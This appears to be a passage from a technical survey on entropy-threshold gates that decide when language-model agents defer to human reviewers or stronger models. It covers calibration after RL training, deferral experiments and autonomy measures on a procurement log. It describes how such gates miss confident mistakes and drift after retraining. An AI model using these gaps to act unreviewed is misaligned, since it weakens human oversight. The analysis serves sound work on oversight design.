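Pal and Bhattacharya find that people handled most of the highest-entropy states in the procurement log, so the 3.07 bits after the approval change measure how much staff varied in their choice of next step. If two clerks chose independently according to the log's frequencies, they would take the same next step between 12% and 37% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the five components of the state has no better basis for choosing than those clerks had. To improve on the agent, she needs something beyond the state, such as the supplier's phone number, a rule that the log doesn't show, or the authority to settle the question.

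If the agent and the reviewer would each be right half the time, escalating takes up the reviewer's time without improving accuracy on average. An entropy gate can't account for this because it measures only the agent's uncertainty. Research on learning to defer, which Lin and colleagues survey, handles it by including the expert's error rate in the objective.

Sometimes a reviewer is the wrong source of help. Lin and colleagues suggest repeating the query or checking another source when search results contradict each other or a software service is unreliable. They suggest going back and replanning when an early error has spread through later steps. For example, if an agent misreads an invoice at step two and becomes uncertain at step six, a reviewer who sees only the options at step six may choose the best of several bad ones.

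Intervening without knowledge can do harm. Yang and colleagues first tried inserting phrases in a fixed pattern, which shortened the model's reasoning on easy problems but reduced its accuracy on hard ones. Their later version generates several possible continuations, including the one the model would have written without intervention, and scores them before choosing one. When a human reviews an agent's plan, the reviewer should likewise be free to approve the original.

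People also intervene when they don't need to. In an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, 72 participants supervised a program that played Pong. Almost half of those who had seen it act correctly in situations like the critical ones in the test still chose to take over. Most people can play Pong adequately, so the study provides little evidence of how much damage unnecessary intervention does in harder work.

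Lin and colleagues argue for estimating the *intervention advantage*, the gain from intervening now instead of letting the agent continue. Unlike entropy, it depends on whether a mistake can still be repaired and on what the intervention would achieve. They also note that there is no standard way to estimate it yet, whereas computing entropy requires only the next-action distribution.

### Confident and wrong

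Yang and colleagues' claim that intervention is pointless at low entropy holds only if the agent is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Recent work suggests that a common way of training language models makes good calibration less likely.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, in fields such as mathematics and programming. One popular method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model's average confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition (AIME) rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy across five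 sets of mathematics problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

Their main measure of overconfidence, positive calibration error, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on the same five sets. Under the paper's formula, this measure counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy, so it should never exceed the ordinary calibration error, which counts all groups. But the ordinary error after training was only 0.248. The researchers must have computed at least one of the two differently from the formula, so the size of the rise is hard to interpret.

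AUROC is a more useful measure for a gate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Training raised confidence but lowered AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749, which means confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, it generally gave higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. After GRPO, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was narrower. Rewarding low entropy made overconfidence worse, while rewarding high entropy reduced it, and a larger reward for high entropy reduced it more. Because these experiments changed entropy deliberately,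 they are better evidence that entropy affects overconfidence than a correlation from a single training run would be.

The effect also appears outside mathematics. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a smaller and older model, on general chat requests, with another model scoring the replies. The entropy of the first token fell steadily throughout training, and the replies became more alike. Tomihari didn't measure whether the model became overconfident in wrong answers, so this is evidence of concentration only.

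Ma and colleagues try to explain the concentration with a proof about optimal policies. The proof shows only that, without a reward for entropy, a policy that puts all its probability on a single right answer is among the best. They claim that every optimal policy does this, but a policy that divides its probability between two right answers earns the same reward. Tomihari's explanation is more convincing. The model's internal representations of different texts tend to point in similar directions, so rewarding a token in one context also raises its probability in others. The rewarded tokens come from the model's own samples, which mostly contain tokens that were already likely, so training makes those tokens even more likely.

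### Repairs, and what they leave for the gate

Jin and colleagues tried to prevent entropy from collapsing. They measured the model's entropy before training and rewarded entropy whenever it fell below that level. Entropy dropped at first but recovered and fluctuated around its original value, and the model became more accurate on the 2024 AIME problems than the one trained without this reward. A model can therefore become more accurate without losing its entropy.

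Ma and colleagues separate confidence from the answer. Their method, DCPO, asks the model to write its answer and then a confidence score. One reward affects only the tokens of the answer, and another affects only the tokens of the score. The target for the score combines the result of that answer with the share of right answers in the whole group. They compared it with methods that mix confidence into the main reward and with a separate classifier that predicts whether the trained model is right:

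| Method | Accuracy, five sets | Calibration error, five sets | AUROC, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.750 |
| GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.736 |
| GRPO plus separate classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 | 0.642 |
| Calibration score in the reward (RLCR) | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.823 |
| Reward adjusted by token confidence (CCGSPG) | 57.6% | 0.230 | 0.833 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.914 |

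DCPO gives well-calibrated scores without the loss of accuracy that the mixed methods suffer. On programming problems it also matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced the average calibration error from 0.287 to 0.175. But it doesn't fix an entropy gate, because it improves the confidence score the model writes down, while GRPO-style training still shapes the answer itself and may still concentrate its distribution. A company using a model trained this way would do better to set a threshold on the written score than on entropy. Jin and colleagues' approach is more relevant for keeping the next-action distribution informative.

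An entropy threshold may stop working after further training that makes the model more confident. Suppose the agent asks a human whenever entropy exceeds 0.5 bits. If the model assigns 88% probability to one of two actions, the entropy is 0.53 bits and the agent asks. If further training raises that probability to 98%, the entropy falls to 0.14 bits and the agent acts alone, whether or not its choices have improved. The designer could lower the threshold until the agent asks as often as before. But if entropy is now worse at distinguishing correct actions from mistakes, the same number of reviews will catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

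The shift may also be uneven. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell faster on text from the field the model had trained in than on other text, so one correction may not suit all of an agent's tasks. The safest policy is to measure each threshold again whenever the model changes, which is difficult if the provider updates the model without notice.

These experiments used mathematics, code and chat, on models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. None measured an agent's next-action distribution in office work, and *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* documents agents whose entropy rose again during training. For a purchasing agent, the change may differ in size and even in direction, so the agent's owner has to measure it.

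### How much the other tests help

Pal and Bhattacharya combine entropy with support and risk tests, which stop the agent in rare or high-risk states. They compute entropy from the log, so retraining the agent can't lower it. The method can still miss a wrong action in a common, low-risk state. This could be a bad habit that all the clerks share or, if a live language model replaced their simulated agent, a confident error that the log's entropy doesn't reflect.

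False alarms are easier to defend than missed mistakes. If a review costs €5 and can prevent a €100 mistake, escalation breaks even when the reviewer corrects a mistake in one of every 20 escalated steps. The other 19 can be false alarms, where the entropy comes from interchangeable actions or harmless differences in habit.

This calculation assumes that reviewers stay attentive, but the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts did not. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes they see, one in ten escalated steps must contain a mistake for the gate to break even. If they catch only about 5%, as those testers did late in a session, every escalated step must contain one. Merging interchangeable actions and removing the supplier's steps from the distribution is therefore worthwhile even when each review takes little effort.

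## How well entropy picks out bad steps in experiments with agents and robots

An entropy gate saves reviewers' time only if entropy is higher on an agent's bad steps than on its good ones. Researchers have tested this by giving language-model agents help when a score computed from the model's own probabilities is high. Piatrashyn and colleagues pass uncertain steps from a small model to a larger one. *ExpSeek* gives a web-browsing agent written advice from another model. *HiRO-Nav* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets a simulated robot reason at length before it moves. In all three, the help comes from a machine, so the experiments test the score but not human review.

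### Scoring an action made of tokens

A language model writes an action such as "go to drawer 3" one token at a time. Suppose the action has $L$ tokens. Write $p_i$ for the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token it wrote, and $H_i$ for the entropy of its whole distribution over tokens at that position. Piatrashyn and colleagues compare three scores:

$$\text{sequence probability} = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\frac{1}{p_i},\qquad \text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\frac{1}{p_i},\qquad \text{mean token entropy} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}H_i.$$

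"Sequence probability" here measures how unlikely the whole string is, so a higher score means less confidence. "Perplexity" is the logarithm of what other papers call perplexity.

Suppose the model is certain of "go" and "to", then gives "drawer" 90% and "cabinet" 10%, and then finds four numbers equally likely. In bits, the scores are:

| Action written | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy |
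|---|---|---|---|
| go to drawer 3 | 2.15 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| go to cabinet 3 | 5.32 | 1.33 | 0.62 |

Mean token entropy is the same in both rows because it measures how spread out the probabilities were across the options, regardless of which one the model picked. The other two scores rise when the model writes something to which it gave a low probability.

The next-action entropy in this example is 2.47 bits, four times the mean token entropy. The mean is lower because it includes two tokens, out of four, that were certain. A longer command with more predictable tokens would have a still lower mean, even if the choice were just as hard. A 2-bit threshold on next-action entropy therefore can't be reused for mean token entropy.

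Sequence probability is more closely related to next-action entropy. Its negative logarithm, averaged over many actions drawn from the model, gives the entropy of the whole string, which here is 0.9 × 2.15 + 0.1 × 5.32 = 2.47 bits. The value for a single action is a noisy estimate of that average.

In the household tasks that Piatrashyn and colleagues use, the model must copy one command exactly from a list, so different wordings of one action are rarely a problem. But the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses an action, and the action score measures only the uncertainty that remains given that reasoning. If the reasoning ends by recommending the fridge, the score will be low, even if a second attempt at the reasoning would have recommended the sink. The model's total uncertainty may therefore be much higher than the score.

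### Telling good steps from bad ones

ROC-AUC is another name for AUROC, here the chance that a bad step scores higher than a good one.

To measure how well entropy picks out bad steps, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran Qwen3-80B, their small model, on 100 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of chores such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. This produced 2,411 steps. The simulation doesn't provide correct answers for individual steps, so they used GPT-5.2 to label them, 1,555 as good and 856 as bad.

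| Score | ROC-AUC, measured on the action | ROC-AUC, measured on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

An ROC-AUC of 0.71 is useful but not impressive. Suppose the scores of good and bad steps follow two bell curves of equal width. A gate that stopped the 15% of steps with the highest scores would catch about 27% of the bad steps, compared with 15% if it stopped the same number at random. A little over a third of its alarms would be false, compared with nearly two thirds at random.

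Two of the three scores measured on the reasoning discriminate poorly, but the third, sequence probability, reaches 0.682, almost level with perplexity on the action. The paper nonetheless concludes that scores measured on the reasoning discriminate poorly. Sequence probability differs from perplexity only in not dividing by length, so the extra information probably comes from length, because the model seems to write longer reasoning before bad steps. If so, token count alone might be a useful signal, though the paper doesn't test this.

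Methods that required more computation did worse. Semantic entropy scored 0.665 on the action, and counting the groups of equivalent samples scored 0.545. The model had to copy a command from a list, so there were few differences in wording for grouping by meaning to correct. The result may not hold for agents that write free text.

I have two doubts about what 0.71 measures, or rather the labelling instructions raise one and the timing of the bad steps raises another.

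GPT-5.2 was told to mark a step as bad if it repeated an action without benefit, returned to a place already searched, handled an irrelevant object or wandered in circles. Reasonable exploration counted as good even if it found nothing. The bad steps in this experiment therefore mostly come from agents that are lost. The score might do worse at catching the single confident mistake that a company would most want to stop, such as paying the wrong supplier.

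The other doubt is that a score could look informative merely by rising with the step number. Bad steps probably cluster late in a run, since an agent still looking for an egg at step 40 is usually in trouble. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, agents' stated confidence (which is not an entropy) did not consistently beat a step counter. Piatrashyn and colleagues compare their scores with random deferral but not with a step counter.

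### Intermediate steps and final answers

*ExpSeek* tests web-browsing agents that search for pages, open them and write an answer. It scores them by the mean token entropy of the whole response, including the reasoning. To label steps as correct or incorrect, the researchers ran the agent five times on each of 170 training questions and paired failed runs with successful ones. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, then compared each pair and marked the steps where the failed run went wrong. Every step of a successful run counted as correct, even if it was useless, which may have blurred the difference between correct and incorrect steps.

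For Qwen3-8B, the smaller of the two agents, entropy separated right from wrong final answers with an ROC-AUC of 0.72, but the figure for intermediate steps was only 0.62. The paper's explanation is that a good web search involves trying several routes, so entropy is often high even when nothing is wrong.

The paper also reports the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, over all possible thresholds, between the share of wrong steps above the threshold and the share of right steps above it. For intermediate steps the gap is 20 percentage points, so a gate that catches half of the wrong steps must also stop at least 30% of the right ones. For final answers the gap is 38 points, so a gate that catches half of the wrong answers could stop as few as 12% of the right ones.

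This suggests that an agent's owner could use entropy to check final answers with some success, and other tests to check steps during the search. Measuring the entropy of the action alone might also help with the intermediate steps, as it did in the household tasks, but the two experiments differ too much to be sure.

Each threshold is the entropy at which a logistic regression predicts a 50% chance that a step is wrong. Because the fit depends on limited data, the researchers repeated it on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and used the middle 95% of the resulting thresholds as a range. The agent never gets advice when a step's entropy is below this range and is always eligible for advice when it is above. Within the range, the chance of being eligible rises linearly with entropy.

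Thresholds for intermediate steps ranged from 0.314 to 0.413 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.877 to 1.384 with Qwen3-32B. The larger model's lowest threshold is more than twice the smaller one's highest, even though both belong to the same family. This is a good reason to measure thresholds again after a model upgrade.

### Deferring to a larger model, compared with asking at random

Almost any help from a better model is useful, so an agent can benefit even when the signal that triggers the help is weak. Measuring what the signal contributes requires a comparison with help given at random at about the same rate, which Piatrashyn and colleagues include. They set the threshold to give an average of five calls to the large model per run, then tested it on 400 ALFWorld tasks and on 200 tasks in MiniGrid, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. Runs in both could last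 up to 50 steps.

With Qwen3-80B as the small model, the success rates were:

| Task and large model | Small model alone | Random deferral | Perplexity deferral | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| MiniGrid, Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

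In the first row, the agent made 1,447 calls to GPT-5.2, about 15% of the 9,898 that GPT-5.2 needed to do all the tasks alone, and succeeded about as often. The runs cost $16.25 in total, compared with $45.21 for GPT-5.2 alone.

This test is weaker evidence for the signal. Random deferral raised the success rate from 68.3% to 77.0%, which is 70% of the total gain. Deferring based on perplexity instead added another 3.8 points. With 400 tasks that either succeed or fail, chance alone would often produce a difference of about 3 points between two independent runs. The test also leaves little room for a good signal to improve on random deferral, which came within 1.3 points of using GPT-5.2 for everything.

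The MiniGrid results are more persuasive. Random deferral made 892 calls to GPT-5.2 and perplexity deferral only 697, yet perplexity did better. The same happened with Qwen3-235B, with 920 calls and 803. Perplexity also beat random deferral in all four rows, which would be a little surprising if it contained no information. (When Llama3.3-70B was the small model on ALFWorld, random deferral made over 20% fewer calls than perplexity, so that comparison is less fair.)

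Mean token entropy, the only one of the three scores that is an entropy, did less well. On MiniGrid with GPT-5.2 it reached 93.0%, the same as random deferral, but with 14% fewer calls. With Qwen3-235B it also reached 93.0%, three points above random. Mean token entropy had separated the labelled steps best and perplexity worst, but the paper's best task results came with perplexity. A score that agrees better with a judge's labels is therefore not necessarily better for deciding when to ask for help.

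The number of calls was also well below the budget. On ALFWorld the target was five per run, and perplexity deferral made 3.6 with GPT-5.2 and 2.9 with Qwen3-480B. The Qwen3-480B figure is 43% below the target, though the paper calls the discrepancy slight.

### Help that comes late

On ALFWorld, the agent asked for help mostly in the later steps of a run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that in failing runs the small model becomes more uncertain as its situation worsens, so its score crosses the threshold more often. The token counts are consistent with late requests. Later prompts are longer because each contains the full history of the run, and the prompts sent to GPT-5.2 averaged about 2,900 tokens with perplexity deferral and 2,200 with random deferral.

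MiniGrid had two peaks, one early and one late. The researchers attribute the early peak to unfavourable starting positions and the late one to the same cause as in ALFWorld.

Late help is less useful because some of the damage is already done and the helper may have few steps left to repair it. Random deferral spreads its calls evenly, so it makes more of them early. This may partly explain why it did so well, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

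The signal also seems to work only when the agent is reasonably competent. When Llama4-Maverick, which was poor at MiniGrid, served as the small model, its requests for help were spread almost evenly over the run. The paper suggests that the model was too weak at the task to be confident at the right times. Deferral still doubled its success rate, but almost any help would have raised it.

### Advice for web agents

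When entropy triggers advice in *ExpSeek*, a second model searches a store of past mistakes, picks the three most relevant topics and writes guidance for the current situation that points the agent in a direction without giving the answer. Average accuracy over four sets of web questions rose from 32.2% to 41.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 45.3% for Qwen3-32B. Two methods that give the agent past experience at the start of the task improved accuracy by less than 3 points on average.

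Qwen3-8B reached 39.1% with advice on final answers alone and 36.6% with advice on intermediate steps alone. The larger agent also did better with advice on answers, but only by 41.2% to 40.8%. This roughly agrees with the finding that entropy is a better signal for answers than for intermediate steps, though advice on an answer may also be more useful.

The researchers then kept the advice the same and changed what triggered it. On two of the question sets, Qwen3-8B performed as follows:

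| Trigger | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: time per question | xbench: accuracy | xbench: time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 29.1% | 67 s | 25.6% | 51 s |
| As often as allowed | 38.8% | 330 s | 36.4% | 300 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 decides | 39.5% | 371 s | 36.6% | 315 s |
| Entropy | 36.9% | 128 s | 37.2% | 144 s |

Using entropy to decide when to give advice kept most of the benefit of constant advice and took less than half the time. Compared with constant advice, it scored about 2 points lower on GAIA and about 1 point higher on xbench. Asking a stronger model whether the agent needed help filtered out very little advice, since Claude declined to intervene at only 7% of its checks on GAIA and 5% on xbench.

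The comparison doesn't include a random trigger. Entropy triggered advice at 32% of checks on GAIA, and we can't tell whether advice at a random 32% would have worked as well. This gap is important because random deferral did so well on ALFWorld.

With the same thresholds, the agent received advice at 58% of checks on xbench. The paper takes this as evidence that the agent asks more when questions are harder. But without advice, the agent's accuracy was only 3.5 points lower on xbench than on GAIA, so difficulty may not fully explain the higher rate. Whatever the cause, thresholds that kept the number of requests manageable on GAIA led to nearly twice the rate on xbench.

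On GAIA, the researchers tried 21 combinations of threshold and minimum gap between interventions. Accuracy reached 43.0% when the agent received advice about twice per question, and barely improved when it received advice more than six times.

### More reasoning for a robot

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a robot has to find a given kind of object in an unfamiliar simulated house. It runs on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text. At each step, the model first proposes a move without reasoning, and the program computes the entropy of the move's first token. If the entropy exceeds 0.6, the same model, rather than a separate helper, reasons in writing and chooses again.

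About 30% of moves had an entropy above 0.6. These tended to come at turning points, where the robot could enter a new area, and close to the target, where it had to decide whether it had finished. Moves along a straight path had low entropy. This pattern is encouraging because a person would expect choices to matter at turning points and near the target.

To choose the threshold, the researchers tested several entropy levels, letting the model reason only when entropy was above the level being tested. They estimated the average value of the model's moves from the rewards that followed, and a threshold of 0.6 gave the highest value. With lower thresholds, the model reasoned on easy moves and did worse. With higher ones, it reasoned too rarely.

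They trained the model on examples of both reasoned and unreasoned moves and then used reinforcement learning, first on moves without reasoning and then on moves with it. On 200 test tasks, the results were:

| When the robot reasons | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after | Path-weighted success after | Tokens per run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49.5% | 70.0% | 48.8% | 820 |
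| Every fifth step | 60.0% | 78.5% | 46.7% | 3,500 |
| Every step | 21.0% | 34.5% | 15.6% | 31,000 |
| When entropy exceeds 0.6 | 59.5% | 81.0% | 57.2% | 2,700 |

Path-weighted success gives less credit for a success if the robot took longer than the shortest possible route.

The most important comparison is with the fixed schedule, in which the agent reasons every fifth step regardless of entropy. The fixed schedule scored half a point higher than the entropy rule before reinforcement learning and 2.5 points lower after it. (The paper's text gives the entropy rule's advantage after training as 4.5 points, but its table gives 2.5.) On 200 tasks, 2.5 points is five tasks, which could easily be luck.

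Entropy has a clearer advantage in efficiency. Its path-weighted success was 8.6 points higher than the fixed schedule's before reinforcement learning and 10.5 points higher after, and it used fewer tokens both times. A plausible explanation is that a robot that reasons on a schedule still reaches the object, but takes a longer route because it makes more wrong turns than one that reasons at key decision points.

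Reasoning at every step performed very badly, which the paper attributes to overthinking. Training probably also contributed, because the training data included examples of reasoning only for the 20% of moves with the highest entropy, so the model was never trained to reason about easy moves. This also puts the fixed schedule at some disadvantage.

Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from better moves made without reasoning. Training raised the entropy rule's result by 21.5 points overall, and 17.5 of those came from the first stage, which trained only those moves. An agent with a gate still takes most of its steps alone, so its skill at those steps limits what any gate can achieve.

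### Why both systems need a pause after help

Zhao and colleagues found that the robot could get stuck proposing one high-entropy move after another, which made it reason repeatedly. They fixed this by letting it reason at most once every five steps. Without this limit, a robot using the entropy rule struggled to outperform one that never reasoned.

Under a similar rule, the web agents can't receive advice two steps in a row. *ExpSeek* says this gives the agent time to use the advice. It also finds that advice raises the entropy of intermediate steps, because the agent considers more routes, but lowers the entropy of final answers. Without a pause, advice could therefore trigger further requests for help even when it had worked.

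A pause after each request is harder to justify when the gate is meant to prevent serious mistakes. When the robot skips a request, it makes one move without reasoning. A purchasing agent could take an ambiguous step alone because a clerk had just answered its previous question. Letting the clerk decide several steps at once would be a safer way to avoid repeated interruptions.

### Replacing the helper with a person

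These helpers differ from human reviewers in ways that affect the results. A larger model can read 30 steps of history in seconds and works as well on its thousandth call as on its first. A person called late into a failing run has to reconstruct what happened, and may approve the agent's suggestion instead of doing so. But a person may also have information that no model in the system has, such as what the user wanted, and this could produce much larger gains than those in the tables above.

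Bonetta and colleagues also use a larger model as the helper for the small policy they train, so the same limit applies. Ren and colleagues did use human helpers for their robots, but they used a conformal rule to decide when to ask, so we can't tell from their results how well an entropy threshold would have worked.

A direct test would send the same reviewers equal numbers of requests from an entropy gate, a random trigger and a fixed schedule. In these experiments, random deferral and the fixed schedule performed close enough to the uncertainty scores that a company should include both in the test before paying for anything more complicated.

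## From single steps to whole tasks

A gate can let most steps through and still interrupt most tasks, because one escalation is enough to bring a human into a case. Pal and Bhattacharya therefore report two shares. *Step-level autonomy* is the share of decisions that pass the gate. *Case-level autonomy* is the share of cases in which every decision passes. Write $G(s) = 1$ if the gate escalates state $s$ and 0 if the agent may act, $n$ for the number of decisions in the log and $M$ for the number of cases. Then

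$$A_{\text{step}} = 1 - \sum_s \frac{N(s)}{n}\,G(s), \qquad A_{\text{case}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c}\mathbf{1}\{G(s) = 0 \text{ at every decision in case } c\}.$$

Suppose ten cases have five decisions each, and the gate stops 14 of the 50 decisions, so step-level autonomy is 72%. Seven cases run without interruption if all 14 stops fall in the other three, but none do if every case has at least one stop.

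### How passes cluster within cases

On the full procurement log, with a minimum of 50 examples and a risk limit of 0.6, the shares are:

| Entropy threshold | Steps that pass | Cases untouched | If steps were independent, 5.3 decisions | If steps were independent, 4 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 53.3% | 7.1% | 3% | 8% |
| 2.0 bits | 72.2% | 49.6% | 18% | 27% |

The last two columns are rough calculations. The average case has 6.34 events and so about 5.3 decisions. If each decision passed independently with probability 0.722, the whole case would pass with probability $0.722^{5.3}$, or about 18%. But cases differ in length, and shorter ones are more likely to pass. The median case has only four decisions, which raises the estimate to 27%.

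At 2.0 bits, the actual share of cases with no stops is far above both estimates, so the stops must be concentrated in some of the cases. The gate stops about 1.5 decisions per case on average, but half the cases have no stops, so the other half average about three each. At 1.5 bits, the actual share lies between the two estimates, so that row is not evidence of clustering.

Some clustering follows from how the states are built. The item type and verification flag stay the same throughout a case, and the value bin often does too, so an order that fails the risk test once will probably fail it again. The gate also checks the same state several times when activities repeat.

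Clustering can also arise without one step affecting the next. Suppose half of all orders are simple and pass each decision with probability 95%, while the other half are awkward and pass with probability 50%. The average pass rate at the first decision is 72.5%. About 40% of five-decision cases then finish without human intervention, twice the 20% obtained by raising 72.5% to the fifth power. Each order's pass rate stays constant, but the rate at the fourth decision is 89% among cases that passed the first three, because most of the awkward orders have already dropped out.

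*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines the same ambiguity in data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Zhao proves that curves of success against task length can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on, as some analysts had concluded from these data. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Running the same task several times helps to separate the two explanations, if the runs are independent. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% under independence, so tasks seem to differ a good deal in difficulty.

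The purchasing log contains each order only once, but the distinction matters in practice. If some kinds of order are simple throughout, the company can identify them at the start and let the agent handle them in full. If completing one step smoothly makes the next clearer, human help early in a case is more useful.

Each case in this log is one line item. Purchase orders contain 3.3 items on average, and an order finishes without a human only if all its items do, so the share of orders that never need a human is probably below 49.6%.

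### The jump near 2 bits

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 bits adds 19 percentage points to step-level autonomy but 42 points to case-level autonomy. Pal and Bhattacharya trace the difference to 33 "gateway states" in the held-out data (the last fifth of cases by completion time). These states pass the support and risk tests and have entropies between 1.5 and 2.0 bits. They account for 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases pass through at least one of them.

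Most of them centre on three routine activities: creating an order item, recording a goods receipt and recording an invoice. Almost every order has to go through these. In the full log, 79.4% of cases start with the creation of an order item, and another 18.5% start with a purchase requisition, which is nearly always followed by the creation of an order item. If the gate stops the agent at the state after that step, the case can't finish without a human, even if the rest of it is clear.

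Held-out cases average about 5.5 decisions, so the 13.4% of decisions made in gateway states come to 0.74 per case. They occur in 69.1% of cases, which gives just under 1.1 per affected case, close to the minimum of one. A case that reaches a gateway state therefore usually does so only once. If a case has only one such stop, removing it can let the agent finish the whole case without stopping.

As a result, changing the threshold by half a bit moves more than four cases in ten from some human involvement to none. The change may be abrupt, because each state has a single entropy and all its cases cross the threshold together. Pal and Bhattacharya place the jump around 2.0 bits, so thresholds of 1.9 and 2.1 could give very different workloads. Recalculating entropy on newer data could have the same effect if it moved a busy state from 2.02 to 1.98 bits, even with the policy unchanged. With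 only 33 such states, a manager could decide on each one directly and record the reason.

### The held-out test

Pal and Bhattacharya ran their simulated agent on the held-out cases and compared its results with predictions from the top probabilities in the earlier 80%:

| Entropy threshold | Step accuracy: predicted | Step accuracy: realised | Safe completion: predicted | Safe completion: realised | No escalation and no mismatch | Reviews per case |
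|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 72.1% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2.0 bits | 67.5% | 63.7% | 40.4% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 65.4% | 61.5% | 35.4% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

Step accuracy covers only the steps where the agent acts. A case counts as a safe completion if, at every step, either the gate escalated or the agent's action matched the log. (The 49.6% in this table is unrelated to the 49.6% of untouched cases in the full log. The two figures merely coincide.)

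The gap in step accuracy averages 3.4 points and never exceeds 4.0 at thresholds from 1 to 3 bits, which is good for a prediction based only on counting. The agreement across thresholds is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because each comparison reuses most of the steps in the one before. For example, every step that passes at 1.5 bits also passes at 2.0. An average over all passing steps can also hide errors in individual states that cancel out.

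The prediction is too high in all three rows. A change in the work is a more likely cause than sampling noise. Splitting by completion time puts slower orders in the held-out group, whose cases average 6.5 events compared with 6.3 in the earlier group. Sampling noise can make the most frequent action look more probable than it is, but the effect should be small in states with hundreds or thousands of examples.

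Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 bits gives the agent another 0.76 decisions per case, and the table implies that only about 48% of them match the log. The jump in case-level autonomy therefore comes largely from letting the agent act at busy points where about half its choices match the log.

With a 2.0-bit gate, the agent handles 42.3% of held-out cases without escalating any step. Only about 38% of those cases, or 16.1% of all held-out cases, match the log at every step. The rest, about 26% of all held-out cases, contain at least one mismatch that no reviewer sees, because nothing was escalated.

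A more sophisticated agent might not do much better with the same information. As *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction* (2023) explains, when identical histories lead to different next steps, no guess can be right more often than the most frequent next step. The average top probability therefore estimates the highest accuracy any agent could reach from these state descriptions.

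Adding the rest of the case's history would raise that limit in principle. Weytjens and Weber (2026), in *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, tested this on seven event logs, including the purchasing log. They compared language models of up to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on each log, with a simple rule that predicts the most common successor of the current activity. The language models were given the whole case so far, but beat the simple rule on only two logs, neither of them the purchasing log. On that log, they learned the common activities and largely ignored the rare ones. Pal and Bhattacharya's agent is therefore a reasonable baseline, at least for predicting what staff did. A live agent that can read emails and contracts has information that none of these models had.

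### What "correct" and "safe" mean here

An action can differ from the log and still be acceptable. According to *BPI Challenge 2019*, the dataset's description, either a user or a batch program that runs at regular intervals can lift the block on an invoice that arrived before its goods. The next event in the log can therefore depend on when the program runs, and an agent that predicted another reasonable event would be marked wrong.

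Scoring agents on how often they match recorded actions can even favour the worse of two agents. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate software through its graphical interface, gives an example with a recorded action, an equally valid alternative and an invalid action. One agent assigns them probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, and another assigns 40%, 10% and 50%. The second agent matches the record twice as often, but it chooses a valid action 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the first.

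Better labels can reduce this problem. *OpenCUA* (2025), a project on computer-use agents, manually listed several valid actions for each step of its test. Agents with higher step scores on that test also completed more tasks in live runs limited to 15 steps. This shows that such scores can rank agents, but not that they accurately estimate any one agent's success rate. A purchasing company could start by listing acceptable alternatives for the 33 gateway states, where the added labels would affect the most cases.

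Safe completion counts every escalated step as right, so a gate that escalated everything would score 100%. At 2.0 bits, the 49.6% consists of 16.1% of cases that the agent completed alone and 33.5% in which a human handled at least one step. Counting the human-assisted cases as safe relies on the untested assumption that reviewers never make mistakes. Cases with any escalation average about 3.9 escalated steps, so if reviewers were right 90% of the time, independently at each step, safe completion would fall to very roughly 38%. The measure also doesn't account for harm, since a mismatch over a storage location and one over a payment both make a case unsafe.

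The test resumes from the recorded case after a mismatch, so it can be too harsh or too lenient. *UItron* (2025), another system for operating graphical interfaces, notes that an agent scored against a record fails the whole task if it fails one step, while a live agent can explore and recover. But a live agent can also carry an error through the rest of a task, which the test doesn't capture.

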